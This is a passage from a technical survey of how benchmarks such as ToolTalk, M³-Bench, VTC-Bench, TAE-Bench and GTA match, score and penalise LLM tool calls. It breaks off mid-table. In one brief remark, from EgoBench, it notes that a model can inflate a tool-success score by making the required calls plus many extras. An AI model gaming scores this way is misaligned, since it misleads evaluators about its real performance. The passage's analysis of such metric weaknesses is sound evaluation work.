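When a task needs one call and the model makes one, the evaluator can compare the two directly. With several calls on each side, the evaluator first has to decide which of the model's calls to compare with which reference call. Comparing them by position is unreliable because one extra call shifts all the later ones. On the Swiss bill, a model that enlarged the photograph and then did everything right scored 0.00 this way. Models also cause mismatches when they reorder steps, retry failed calls, split one step into two, or merge two steps into one.

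### One-to-one matching in ToolTalk

In *ToolTalk*, Farn and Shin (2023) let each reference call match at most one of the model's calls. Their text-only benchmark has 78 conversations with an assistant that can use 28 simulated tools for jobs such as sending email, setting alarms and checking the weather. The 28 easy conversations need one call each, and the 50 hard ones need at least three.

For each reference call, a program searches the model's calls and takes the first equivalent one. If the tool changes something, for example by sending an email, the program judges equivalence by comparing the parameters. The recipients can be in any order, and the message can be worded differently as long as a text-similarity score stays above 0.9. If the tool only looks something up, the program compares the results, so two different searches that return the same email count as equivalent.

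A conversation succeeds if every reference call has a match and the model took no incorrect action. A call is an incorrect action if it used a tool that changes something, ran without an error, and matched no reference call. The table shows the results in percent for two models from 2023.

| Measure | GPT-3.5, easy | GPT-3.5, hard | GPT-4, easy | GPT-4, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.7 | 26.0 | 92.8 | 50.0 |
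| Recall | 89.3 | 69.7 | 96.4 | 79.0 |
| Precision | 42.4 | 54.6 | 69.2 | 74.9 |
| Incorrect actions | 5.0 | 23.9 | 3.8 | 25.1 |

GPT-3.5 succeeded on 85.7% of the easy conversations with a precision of only 42.4%. Its recall means it matched 25 of the 28 reference calls, so it must have made about 59 calls. Most of the other 34 did not affect its success rate, because extra lookups don't count against success. Farn and Shin chose this rule because an extra lookup may still be useful, while a message to the wrong person can do harm. On the hard conversations, GPT-3.5's precision was higher but its success rate was far lower, because it missed more calls and took more incorrect actions.

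The printed pseudocode never excludes a model's call from further matching once it has matched. If the reference and the model both make the same call twice, both reference calls match the model's first call, which counts only once, so recall is 0.50 instead of 1.00. *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (2026), which trains models using matched calls, avoids this by treating repeated calls as separate items.

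### Finding the best set of pairs

Matching each reference call to the first model call that fits can also leave another reference call without a match. Suppose a user has one bill in francs and another in euros, and the reference contains a separate search for each exchange rate. The model first searches for both rates, then for the franc rate alone. A program scores the similarity of each reference search to each model search and accepts pairs that score at least 0.60.

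| | Model's search for both rates | Model's search for the franc |
|---|---|---|
| Reference search for the franc | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Reference search for the euro | 0.88 | 0.55 |

If the program starts with the franc and takes the first acceptable search, it pairs the franc with the search for both rates. The only option left for the euro search scores 0.55, which is too low to match, so the program finds one match. Swapping the pairs gives two matches, which score 0.85 and 0.88.

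The Hungarian algorithm solves this problem by giving every possible pair a score, such as 1 minus the similarity, and finding the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total score. *ToolDreamer* (2025) uses it to pair hypothetical tools that a model generates with real ones. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation library, uses a related method that finds the largest possible number of matches when each pair of calls either matches or doesn't.

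Other evaluators don't use one-to-one pairing. *ARCHER* (2026) counts a call as correct if it matches any reference call and comes at the right position in the run. The position requirement limits repeated matches to the same reference call. Without it, three identical ReadText calls could all match one reference call, for a precision of 1.00 instead of 0.33. *NoRA* (2026), which tests reasoning about actions in first-person scenes rather than tool calls, scored the same outputs with and without one-to-one pairing. Pairing lowered every system's score, although for most models the same clips remained easy or hard.

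*ToolLIFT* (2026) uses an LLM judge to look for a predicted call to each reference tool, check its parameters and ignore any extra calls. Zhou and colleagues argue against using judges for this because a judge may favor models trained like itself, give credit for long explanations, and leave no record of which calls it compared.

Pairing rules can also affect how models behave, because some developers use the resulting scores as training rewards. *ToolRL* (2025) finds the best matching between a model's calls and the reference calls, then rewards correct tool names, parameter names and values. *MATCH* (2026) gives no credit for parameters attached to the wrong tool. It neither rewards nor penalizes unmatched extra calls, so its tool score does not discourage them.

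### How M³-Bench pairs calls

M³-Bench applies the Hungarian algorithm to multimodal tasks. Zhou and colleagues gave models access to 232 tools on 27 servers through the Model Context Protocol. The benchmark's 28 kinds of task include pricing the products on a shelf and planning a fishing trip from a photograph of a fish.

The 211 reference trajectories contain 1,337 calls in 644 steps, an average of about six calls and three steps per task. Calls within a step run in parallel. For example, one reference trajectory for cutting every animal out of a picture detects the animals in the first step and makes four crops in the second.

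The references began as a model's attempts at each task. A judge model rejected attempts with factual errors or steps in an impossible order. From the rest, it removed failed and redundant calls, and it merged calls that could run in parallel. People then checked the results. In a blind comparison, 30 researchers preferred the edited trajectory to the original in 589 of 600 cases. This is good evidence that editing improved the trajectories, but not that the references include every valid route.

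The pairing then works as follows:

1. A program writes each call as a line of text with the tool's name and its parameters.
2. A sentence encoder turns each line into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
4. It considers only pairs that call the same tool, and rules out those with a similarity below 0.6.
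5. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the best one-to-one pairs for each tool.

For vectors x and y, the similarity is:

cosine similarity = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

The encoder comes from the line of work begun by *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which found that vectors taken directly from the language model BERT work badly with cosine similarity. Sentence encoders are therefore trained specifically for such comparisons.

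The pairing does not depend on which step a call belongs to, so if a model's first attempt fails and it corrects the call later, the corrected call can still match the reference.

The 0.6 threshold, and a stricter one of 0.8 for strong matches, agreed best with human ratings of 40 pairs of calls, a small sample for 232 tools. Like other measures of text similarity, an encoder's similarity score may also be high for two calls that differ in a small but important way, such as euros instead of dollars in the earlier ConvertCurrency call.

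*HiDiffTIR* (2026) compares the parts of a call directly. The ConvertCurrency call would get full marks for the tool's name and 0.6 for parameter names, because the two calls share three of the five names that appear in either. It would also get credit for one exact value out of four.

### Steps, order and merging

Once Zhou and colleagues have the pairs, they calculate six measures. The first three ignore steps. Two of them are recall and precision, calculated as before from the number of matched calls. The third is:

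parameter similarity = total similarity of strong matches / number of strong matches

The other three compare the arrangement of calls into steps.

**Step coherence** falls when the model spreads one reference step over several of its own. Each reference step scores 1/k, where k is the number of model steps that contain its matches. The overall score weights each reference step by its number of matches:

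step coherence = sum of (matches × 1/k) / total matches

**Order consistency** compares pairs of matches that are in different steps in both the reference and the model's run:

order consistency = 1 − pairs in reversed order / comparable pairs

**Merge purity** falls when the model combines calls from different reference steps into one step:

merge purity = 1 − H / log G

G is the number of reference steps with at least one match. H is an entropy that measures how mixed the model's steps are. For a single model step, the entropy is −Σ q log q, where q is the share of the step's matches that comes from each reference step. H is the average of these values, with more weight on steps with more matches. Both q and the weights use similarity, so a close match counts for more than a weak one.

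Suppose the reference for the Swiss bill has four calls in three steps: reading the bill and searching for the exchange rate in parallel, calculating the tip in francs, and converting the tip to dollars with Calculator. The model makes six calls and does the final conversion without a tool.

| Model's step | Call | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReadText on "bil.jpg", which fails | None |
| 2 | ReadText on "bill.jpg" | Reference step 1 |
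| 2 | CropImage on "bill.jpg" | None |
| 3 | Calculator, for the tip in francs | Reference step 2 |
| 4 | WebSearch, for the exchange rate | Reference step 1 |
| 4 | WebSearch, for Swiss tipping customs | None |

Three of the four reference calls have a match, so recall is 0.75. Three of the model's six calls match, so precision is 0.50.

A closer match can lower parameter similarity, because the formula can leave out a weaker match. Suppose the ReadText and Calculator matches have a similarity of 1.00, while the exchange-rate searches differ in wording and score 0.70. The formula leaves out the searches, so parameter similarity is 1.00. If the searches had scored 0.82, the formula would have included them, and parameter similarity would have been 0.94.

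The first reference step has two matches in different model steps, so it scores 1/2. The second has one match and scores 1. Step coherence is (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1) / 3, or 0.67.

Two pairs of calls can be compared for order. ReadText comes before Calculator in both runs, but the exchange-rate search comes before Calculator in the reference and after it in the model's run. One of the two pairs is inverted, so order consistency is 0.50.

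This inversion is harmless because calculating the tip in francs doesn't require the exchange rate. Zhou and colleagues intend the measure to detect reversed steps that depend on each other, but the formula counts every comparable pair, including independent calls like these.

Merge purity is 1.00 because no model step contains matches from two reference steps. If the model had called ReadText and Calculator in the same step, merge purity would have fallen to about 0.33, assuming equal similarities. Combining those calls would be a real mistake, because the model would have had to write the calculation before receiving the prices.

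A weak model that matches one or two easy calls could score well on how those calls are arranged. Zhou and colleagues therefore multiply each task's three step measures by the task's recall, and give tasks with more reference calls more weight in the average. For this run, step coherence becomes 0.50, order consistency 0.38 and merge purity 0.75.

*AuditKIT* measures parallel calls more directly. Its parallel recall is the share of parallel groups in the reference that the model also makes in one turn. It is 0 for the bill, because the model reads the bill and looks up the exchange rate in separate turns. Among the model's turns with at least two matched calls, parallel precision is the share in which those calls all belong to one reference turn. The run has no turns with at least two matched calls, so *AuditKIT* omits the score instead of recording a zero.

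Making independent calls one at a time may be slower, but it can still produce the right result. *AuditKIT* therefore describes these scores as measuring agreement with the reference, not task success.

In a small test on BFCL, Qwen2.5-7B had a parallel recall of 0.83 on requests that needed several different calls. Its F1 on calls was 0.905, but only 80% of its answers had exactly the right set of calls. Parallel precision was 1.00 for both models in the test. We can learn little from this score, because each reference had only one turn, so the models could not mix calls from different turns.

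### GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku

Zhou and colleagues tested 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The next table shows six of them, with F1 calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.627 | 0.264 | 0.37 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.501 | 0.449 | 0.47 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.465 | 0.387 | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.38 | 7.0 |
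| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.193 | 0.480 | 0.28 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.143 | 0.073 | 0.10 | 12.3 |

GPT-5 matched the most reference calls, but nearly three quarters of its calls had no match. It made more than twice as many calls as the references contained, even though the prompt included a warning that extra calls might lower the score. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest precision of all 14 models but matched fewer than one in five reference calls. Zhou and colleagues reasonably interpret its short runs as incomplete work rather than efficiency.

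Making many calls doesn't guarantee high recall. Qwen2.5-VL-72B made almost as many calls as GPT-5 but matched fewer than a quarter as many reference calls.

GPT-5 ranks first on the paper's average score but fifth on F1, where Gemini 2.5 Pro leads, partly because recall strongly affects the average. In the per-task results, the average score is the plain mean of eight measures, and recall enters directly into at least four of them: recall itself and the three step measures.

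Four LLM judges score each run on the other two measures in the average, and Zhou and colleagues discard the highest and lowest scores. "Task completion" covers the plan, the tool results and the final answer, while "information grounding" covers how many of the reference's key steps appear in the run. GPT-5 scored 0.671 for task completion and 0.657 for information grounding. GLM-4.5V scored 0.285 for task completion although it matched only 1.3% of the reference calls. The judges don't see the reference when they score task completion, and they can award up to six of the ten points for planning and process.

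### Replaying the calls

A missing match doesn't show whether a call failed or just differed from the reference, so Zhou and colleagues also replayed each model's calls and sorted them into five outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Illegal format | The software could not read the call |
| Unknown tool | The call named a tool that was not available |
| Invalid parameters | The tool existed but rejected its parameters |
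| Successful, resource not found | The call ran but did not find what it asked for |
| Successful | The call ran and returned a result |

Their examples show how the first three happen. GLM-4.5V wrapped a nutrition lookup in markers the software did not accept. Qwen2.5-VL-72B tried to read a film poster with "ocr/perform" when the tool's name was "ocr/perform_ocr". It repeated the mistake, invented several film-database tools, and then told the user the film was not showing near New York. InternVL 3.5 tried to create a spreadsheet without saying where to save it.

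Better models had a larger share of successful calls. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor results of Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GLM-4.5V more to syntactic errors (invented tools and failure to follow schemas) than to weak planning.

Some wrong calls still count as successful. In one task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had to compare air quality at two landmarks. It wrongly placed a Tokyo landmark in Xining, China, and searched for it there. The map tool returned coordinates for Xining without an error. Replaying the call would not reveal the mistake, but comparing it with a reference search for the Tokyo landmark could.

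### Scores that mostly repeat recall

Order consistency is low for every model in M³-Bench, and GPT-5 has the best score, 0.290. Based on the appendix, this score may have a cause other than GPT-5 often reversing the steps.

In the shelf-pricing task, all 14 models scored 0.000 for order consistency. Searches for different products don't depend on each other, so a reference can put them all in one step. That leaves no pairs to compare, so the formula divides by zero. Zhou and colleagues apparently recorded these cases as 0, although nothing was out of order. Merge purity is also undefined when only one reference step has matches, but in that case the model seems to get full marks, which are then multiplied by recall. Grok 4, for example, scored 0.700 for both recall and merge purity on this task.

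The barcode task shows the same effect. In the published example, the reference calls scan a book's barcode and then look up the book. GPT-5 Nano matched half the reference calls in this task and scored 0.000 for order. If it matched one of the two calls each time, there was no matched pair that could be in the wrong order. Low order consistency in M³-Bench can therefore result from missing calls or single-step tasks, as well as from reversed steps.

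Some of the appendix results also look like copying errors. Twelve of the 14 models have the same scores on a museum task as on a solar-flare task, on every measure, even though the two tasks use different tools. Several models also have the same judge scores on many tasks. The per-task rankings are therefore less reliable than the overall results.

The printed formula for parameter similarity averages only matches with a similarity of at least 0.8, so its result cannot be lower than 0.8, but the published scores range from 0.011 to 0.583. Zhou and colleagues say that they multiply the three step measures by recall. They don't mention doing this for parameter similarity, but dividing its published scores by recall suggests that they did.

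| Model | Recall | Published parameter similarity | Similarity divided by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.627 | 0.583 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.481 | 0.462 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.501 | 0.433 | 0.86 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.193 | 0.166 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.200 | 0.168 | 0.84 |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.85 |

Dividing parameter similarity by recall gives between 0.84 and 0.96 for all 14 models, as expected for an average similarity between matched calls. But multiplying by recall doesn't explain everything, because Grok 4's ratio on the shelf-pricing task is 0.496 / 0.700, or 0.71, which is below the formula's minimum. The calculation may have included weaker matches with similarities between 0.6 and 0.8, or counted tasks with no strong matches as zero.

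Zhou and colleagues conclude that multimodal models have persistent gaps in "argument fidelity", meaning the accuracy of their parameters. The low parameter-similarity scores are weak evidence for this, because most of the variation in them comes from recall. GLM-4.5V scored only 0.011, even though the parameters in the few calls it matched were about as close to the reference as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

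The conclusion may still be correct, because bad parameters can be hidden in the recall score. If a model calls the right tool with parameters so wrong that the similarity is below 0.6, the call has no match and recall falls, just as it does when the model calls the wrong tool or makes no call. An evaluator could separate these causes by running the matching again on tool names alone. If a reference call then gained a match, the model had called the right tool with poor parameters.

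## Redundant calls

A redundant call gives the model nothing new, but its result usually stays in the context, and the model processes it again at every later step. Redundant calls may be very common. Ye, Yao and colleagues (*CARE-PO*, 2026) examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks for general assistants. They judged that 68.0% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as redundant, which evaluators disagree about.

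### Four definitions and one trajectory

*ToolMATH*'s rule, which counts only a second call with the same tool and identical parameters, is the strictest.

Evaluators with a reference trajectory can instead treat every call not in it as surplus. These surplus calls lower precision over matched calls.

*VTC-Bench* works backward from the final answer to the original image and keeps the shortest sequence of calls that produces the answer. This sequence is the effective chain, and any call outside it counts as wasted.

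*Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests each call by the evidence it returned. A call fails if it returned nothing new that the answer needed, or if the model did not use what it returned.

Suppose a model that can see images has to calculate a 15% tip on the food from an image of a restaurant bill, but the prices are too small to read unless the image is enlarged. The reference sequence of calls is ReadText on bill.jpg, then Calculator. The model makes five calls, and "yes" marks the calls each definition counts as redundant.

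| Call | What it returned | Identical call | Not in the reference | Outside the effective chain | No new or used evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropImage | 18.50, with the second price cut off | | Yes | Yes | |
| CropImage, same box | The same picture | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CropImage, box 20 pixels lower | Both prices | | Yes | | |
| ReadText on the lower crop | Both prices again | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
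| Calculator | 6.00 | | | | |
| **Redundant calls** | | **1** | **4** | **3** | **2** |

Only the repeated crop is redundant under all four definitions. The reference comparison counts the most calls as redundant because the benchmark's reference solution runs ReadText on the whole photograph, without cropping. If only tool names had to match, ReadText would count as correct and the total would be 3.

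The effective chain omits the original crop because the lower crop shows both prices and is enough by itself. The evidence test keeps both crops because each showed a price the model had not yet seen. An evaluator who treated the two prices as one piece of evidence might disagree.

### Exact repeats and extra calls

An exact-match rule is easy to apply and leaves little doubt about what counts as a repeat. *ToolMATH*'s software sorts the parameters and standardizes the numbers before comparing two calls, so it should still detect a repeat if the model writes 2.0 instead of 2. When it finds a repeat, it returns the earlier result from a cache and reminds the model not to make the same call again. The rule suits this benchmark because its tools are mathematical functions that always give the same output for the same input. By contrast, repeating a live web search or rereading a file that the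 model has since edited could return something new.

The exact-match rule also misses repeated searches that are worded differently. One model that Long and colleagues trained had to find out when a game was coming to the Nintendo Switch. Its first search returned the date, but it ran eight more before answering. All nine queries differed, so the exact-match rule would count no redundant calls, while the evidence test would count eight.

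Comparison with a reference catches rewording, but some scores ignore extra calls. *EgoBench* points out that a model can inflate its tool-success score by making all the required calls and many others. The benchmark limits each run to 200 calls and separately checks that the final state of the database is correct. Its efficiency measures also count every repeated call, so repetition lowers the score.

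### Attempted and effective calls in VTC-Bench

*VTC-Bench* has 680 questions about images and 32 tools from OpenCV, an image-processing library. The tools can, for example, rotate an image, remove noise, detect edges or measure an outline. The tasks include reading degraded text, counting objects and solving geometry problems. Reference solutions average 5.04 tool calls.

The benchmark's efficiency score compares the effective chains with everything the model tried:

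call efficiency = calls in the effective chains / all calls

The next table shows the results for eight models.

| Model | Call rate (%) | Calls per task | Effective calls per task | Call efficiency (%) | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 94.0 | 5.04 | 1.84 | 36.5 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 93.2 | 1.89 | 1.20 | 63.5 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3 | 13.23 | 2.22 | 16.8 | 40.7 |
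| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.6 | 2.19 | 1.51 | 69.0 | 38.1 |
| o3 | 93.7 | 9.77 | 1.68 | 17.2 | 36.8 |
| GPT-4o | 65.4 | 2.26 | 1.38 | 61.1 | 33.8 |
| o4-mini | 76.6 | 3.63 | 1.04 | 28.7 | 32.5 |
| DeepEyes | 66.3 | 1.90 | 1.21 | 63.7 | 29.3 |

Across these eight models, those that called tools on more tasks tended to pass more tasks, with a correlation of about 0.76 between call rate and pass rate. Call efficiency had almost no correlation with pass rate (about −0.04). Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash passed nearly the same share of tasks, although Pro made 2.7 times as many calls.

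Efficiency doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. A model that makes one call and draws a wrong answer from it has an efficiency of 100%. GPT-4o and DeepEyes look efficient mainly because they made few calls.

*VTC-Bench* attributes the surplus calls to trial and error, which is plausible for GPT-5.2, which made about 11 calls per task outside the effective chain. The table gives little support for the paper's other conclusion, that general-purpose models are more efficient than models trained specifically for tool use. GPT-5.2, which the paper classes as general-purpose, was the least efficient of the eight, while DeepEyes, a specialized model, was the second most efficient.

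### Necessary evidence

Long and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter multimodal model, NTEP-8B, to make fewer wasteful calls. It can crop the image, search for similar images and search for text. For each training question, a teacher model listed the pieces of evidence that the answer required and the tool for obtaining each one. The training reward for a run has three parts: one for a correct answer, one for valid format, and a process reward for how the model gathered evidence. Before scaling, the process reward is:

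process reward = (0.7 × evidence obtained + 0.3 × goals targeted − 0.3 × off-goal calls − 0.1 × repeated goals) / pieces of evidence required

They then used an LLM judge to label every call in 300 runs per model. All figures are percentages of calls.

| Model | Necessary and used | Redundant | Off goal | Wrong tool | Evidence unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTEP-8B | 78.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 14.5 | 3.8 |
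| NTEP-8B without the repeat penalty | 60.2 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 3.8 |
| SenseNova-MARS-8B | 69.0 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 18.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before this training | 63.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 24.6 | 2.5 |

NTEP-8B made necessary calls and used their results 78.8% of the time, compared with 69.0% for SenseNova-MARS-8B, the strongest competing agent in the study. It was also slightly more accurate, averaging 70.3% across seven benchmarks against 68.3%. The new method's redundancy was 13.5% without its penalty for repeated goals and 1.0% with it, compared with 8.8% for SenseNova-MARS-8B.

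The penalty seems to have been essential. Without it, the trained model repeated itself more than the Qwen model it started from, and a smaller share of its calls were necessary.

The four failure labels can overlap, so the judge assigns them in a fixed order: redundant, off goal, wrong tool, then unused. A call that fits several labels gets only the earliest. Suppose 10 of 100 calls repeat earlier evidence, 6 of those 10 also use the wrong tool, and 8 other calls use the wrong tool. The fixed order gives 10% redundant and 8% wrong tool. If "wrong tool" came before "redundant", the same calls would give 4% redundant and 14% wrong tool. The order doesn't affect the share of necessary calls, but it gives the highest possible share of redundant calls and may hide other mistakes.

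Human reviewers agreed with the judge in 97 of 100 cases, but those cases included judgments of answer correctness as well as labels for individual calls, so agreement on redundancy alone could be lower. The judge also seems to have determined the process reward during training, so NTEP-8B may have partly learned what that judge accepts.

### Credit for preparation in TAE-Bench

A call can be useful without returning any evidence. Suppose the photograph of the bill is sideways. The model writes a short script to turn it upright, runs the script and reads the text in the new file. Only the last call returns a price, so a test that checks only whether each call returned evidence would mark the first two as redundant.

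Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, address this problem with TAE-Bench, a benchmark of 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. Three people solved each task independently. From their solutions, the team built an evidence graph, which links the facts, intermediate results and file states that a solution may need. A program then labels each call as follows:

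1. A call that fails is an error.
2. A call with the same tool and parameters as an earlier successful call is a repeat.
3. Any other call is effective if it is the first to establish something in the evidence graph.
4. The program traces which earlier calls produced the files that the effective calls used, or located them, and labels those calls effective too.
5. The remaining calls are redundant.

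In the sideways-bill example, writing the script and running it both earn credit because they lead to the prices. If the model had never opened the upright copy, neither call would have earned credit. An identical retry after a failed call can also earn credit, because the program checks for repeats only against earlier successful calls.

The effective interaction rate is the share of a model's calls labeled "effective", averaged over the tasks it solved. On the 43 tasks that require the model to work out an approach, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28. Astra averaged 26.2 calls per task with an effective rate of 52.4%, while Kimi averaged 62.4 calls with a rate of 33.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest rate of the 27 models on these tasks, 60.6%, but solved only 22 of them.

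All 27 models had lower effective rates on these tasks than on the 148 routine ones. They may have wasted more calls, but working out an approach also involves testing ideas that turn out to be wrong. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs may give no credit for some useful exploration.

A model can make fewer calls than another and still have a lower effective rate. On 127 tasks that both models solved, Kimi-K3.1-Pro averaged 27.0 calls and the older Kimi-K3 averaged 29.7, but the newer model's effective rate was 2.6 points lower.

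### Similar scores with 3.6 times the calls

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 tasks on interpreting scientific images and gives models tools for running code and inspecting images. Each model attempts every task three times and gets credit only if all three answers are correct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task.

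This comparison can't show that most of Sonnet's calls were redundant, because Sonnet might need measurements to reach an answer that GPT-6.1 Sol can reach by looking. A better test would limit the number of calls Sonnet can make and see whether its score falls.

The gap in calls between the models also differed between routine and harder tasks. On TAE-Bench's routine tasks, Sonnet averaged 15.7 calls and GPT-6.1 Sol 14.9. On the harder tasks, Sonnet made slightly fewer calls than GPT-6.1 Sol, averaging 22.6 against 23.9.

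Artificial Analysis published several models' attempts at one task, which is to find the molecular weight of a faint protein spot labeled 22. The correct range is 40–50 kilodaltons.

| Model | Turns | What it did | Answer (kilodaltons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Enlarged the image once and looked at it | 40–50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | Measured the scale, enhanced the contrast and calculated the weight | 40–50 |
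| Grok 4.7 | 27 | Checked the area repeatedly with grids and reference lines | 50–70 |

Grok seems to have based its answer on the position of the printed "22" instead of the spot. Sonnet calculated separate values for the two, about 53 for the label and 48.7 for the spot. Its extra calls therefore guarded against Grok's mistake, although Astra got the right answer without them. Grok made more checks than Sonnet, but they didn't correct the error.

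### When a repeated call is worth making

The decision to make a call may be right even if the call only confirms what the model already believes. Suppose a model misreads the prices on 5% of bills, and ReadText also misreads 5%, with independent errors. If the model checks every bill with ReadText, both readings will be correct about 90% of the time. An evaluator who looks only for new evidence would mark those checks as redundant. But both readings will be wrong on only 0.25% of bills, so checking every bill gives the model a chance to catch nearly all of its mistakes.

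Running ReadText again on the same file would be a much less useful check than using a different tool, a clearer crop or a different method of measurement, because it would probably repeat the same error.

In one example from *VTC-Bench*, a model accepted a tool's output without comparing it with the original image and missed the correct target. A check could have prevented this failure, but the benchmark's efficiency score penalizes checks that confirm a correct result, because they lie outside the effective chain.

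Ye and colleagues also count rechecking a confirmed result as redundant. They group it with other calls that return no new information, such as aimless searches, and find that this group is the most common form of waste but the least harmful. Wrong answers were more often associated with near-identical repeats and with clues that the model saw but never followed up. A model may repeat itself when it is already stuck, so this doesn't show that the repeats caused the wrong answers.

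Checking tool results does not necessarily increase the total number of calls. *RSure-Agent* (2026) describes a system that analyzes remote-sensing data and verifies the results of its tools. On the EarthBench benchmark, the system averaged 1.79 calls for every call in an expert's solution, including the follow-up calls that its checks triggered. Earth-Agent, also built on GPT-5, averaged 2.41 and was less accurate. This compares two whole systems, so the checks may not be the reason for the difference.

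Long and colleagues' process reward allows for some retries. If a call targets the right evidence but fails to obtain it, another attempt subtracts 0.1 from the reward and, if it succeeds, adds 0.7, before division by the number of pieces of evidence. A retry therefore raises the expected reward if its chance of success is above 1/7, or about 14%.

However, it gives no credit for checking evidence the model already has. In their theoretical analysis, Long and colleagues assume that once the model has all the necessary evidence, further calls can't affect whether its answer is correct, which rules out any benefit from checking. This assumption is reasonable when the first search result clearly states a game's release date, but not when the model may have misread a blurred price.

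An evaluator can safely penalize an identical call when the earlier one succeeded, the input has not changed and the tool always returns the same output. For other repeats, the evaluator needs to check what the model was uncertain about and whether the new call could have resolved it.

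## Scoring in stages, from format to final answer

Software can only run a call that it can read, and correct parameters are little use in a call to the wrong tool. Many evaluators therefore use staged scoring, which judges each level of a call only if it passed the earlier ones. M³-Bench's replay outcomes work this way for the levels that a program can check without a reference. However, each level's score covers only the calls that reached it, so the score's denominator depends on how many calls passed the earlier levels, and the score changes with it.

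### Three values for parameter accuracy

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks that each need one tool call. A model attempts a call on 90 of them. Software can read 81 of these calls, 63 of those name the right tool, and 42 of those 63 also have the right parameters.

| Level | Tasks that pass | Lost at this level | Share of the previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call attempted | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Call readable | 81 | 9 | 90% |
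| Right tool | 63 | 18 | 78% |
| Right parameters | 42 | 21 | 67% |

The model's parameter accuracy is 42% over all tasks, 52% over readable calls (42/81) and 67% over calls to the right tool (42/63). Each of these denominators appears in some papers, and some papers report parameter accuracy without identifying the denominator.

A developer who wants to know how often users will get a correct call needs the 42%. One deciding whether to rewrite the parameter descriptions needs the 67%, because those descriptions can't help a model that has picked the wrong tool. The 52% is harder to use because it mixes errors in tool choice with errors in parameters.

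The percentages in the last column multiply to give the overall 42%, so it is easy to calculate how much an improvement at one level would raise that figure. But the calculation needs an assumption that can easily be wrong.

### What repairing one level would gain

A second model also attempts 90 calls, but it often breaks the format.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Call attempted | 90 | 90 |
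| Call readable | 81 | 45 |
| Right tool | 63 | 40 |
| Right parameters | 42 | 36 |
| Parameter accuracy, all tasks | 42% | 36% |
| Parameter accuracy, readable calls | 52% | 80% |
| Parameter accuracy, right tool | 67% | 90% |

The second model does worse across all tasks but much better on the calls that software could read. It seems to need little more than fixing its call format. If all 90 of its calls were readable and 80% were correct, as with the 45 readable ones, it would get 72 tasks right.

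That figure holds only if the unreadable calls were no harder than the rest, and they may well have been harder. Long expressions and nested parameters give a model more chances both to leave out a bracket and to get a value wrong. If only 40% of the 45 unreadable calls had the right tool and parameters, repairing them would bring the total to 54. Based on the counts alone, the total could be anywhere from 36 to 81.

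*Inference for Reasoning Models* tested constrained decoding on Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose only about a third as much as the share of valid calls, so if the other calls stayed the same, only about a third of the repaired calls were correct.

### GTA's five scores

*GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) scored several levels of tool use and the final answer on the same tasks. The models it tested are long out of date, but other researchers still use the benchmark.

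People wrote GTA's 229 tasks, which come with 252 images such as screenshots, tables and handwritten notes. The wording could not give away the tools, so a task could not simply ask for a description of an image, which would point to the ImageDescription tool. Three annotators then solved the tasks with 14 working tools and recorded 728 calls, about three per task. They dropped any task on which a tool failed, for instance by misreading text, so GTA hardly tests how models cope with faulty tools. Most of the 16 models could not process images directly and had to use tools to get information about them.

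Wang and colleagues tested the models in two modes. In step-by-step mode, the model predicts each step from the correct earlier steps (teacher forcing), and no tools run. In end-to-end mode, the model calls the tools itself and relies on its own earlier steps.

| Score | Mode | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| InstAcc | Step by step | Share of steps without an error |
| ToolAcc | Step by step | Accuracy of tool choice |
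| ArgAcc | Step by step | Accuracy of parameter names, according to the paper's definition |
| SummAcc | Step by step | Accuracy of the final answer when the model has all the reference steps |
| AnsAcc | End to end | Accuracy of the final answer when the model makes its own calls |

AnsAcc leaves out the 57 tasks that ask for an image. Another 156 have a definite answer, and the reply must contain every phrase on one list and none on another. The remaining 16 ask for a description. For these, the score is the reply's cosine similarity to the closest of three human answers, so a vague reply on the right subject gets partial credit. A model that averaged 0.5 on those 16 tasks and got everything else wrong would still score almost 5 points on AnsAcc.

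The table gives the results for ten models, in percent.

| Model | InstAcc | ToolAcc | ArgAcc | SummAcc | AnsAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.2 | 61.4 | 37.9 | 75.0 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 70.4 | 35.2 | 72.8 | 41.5 |
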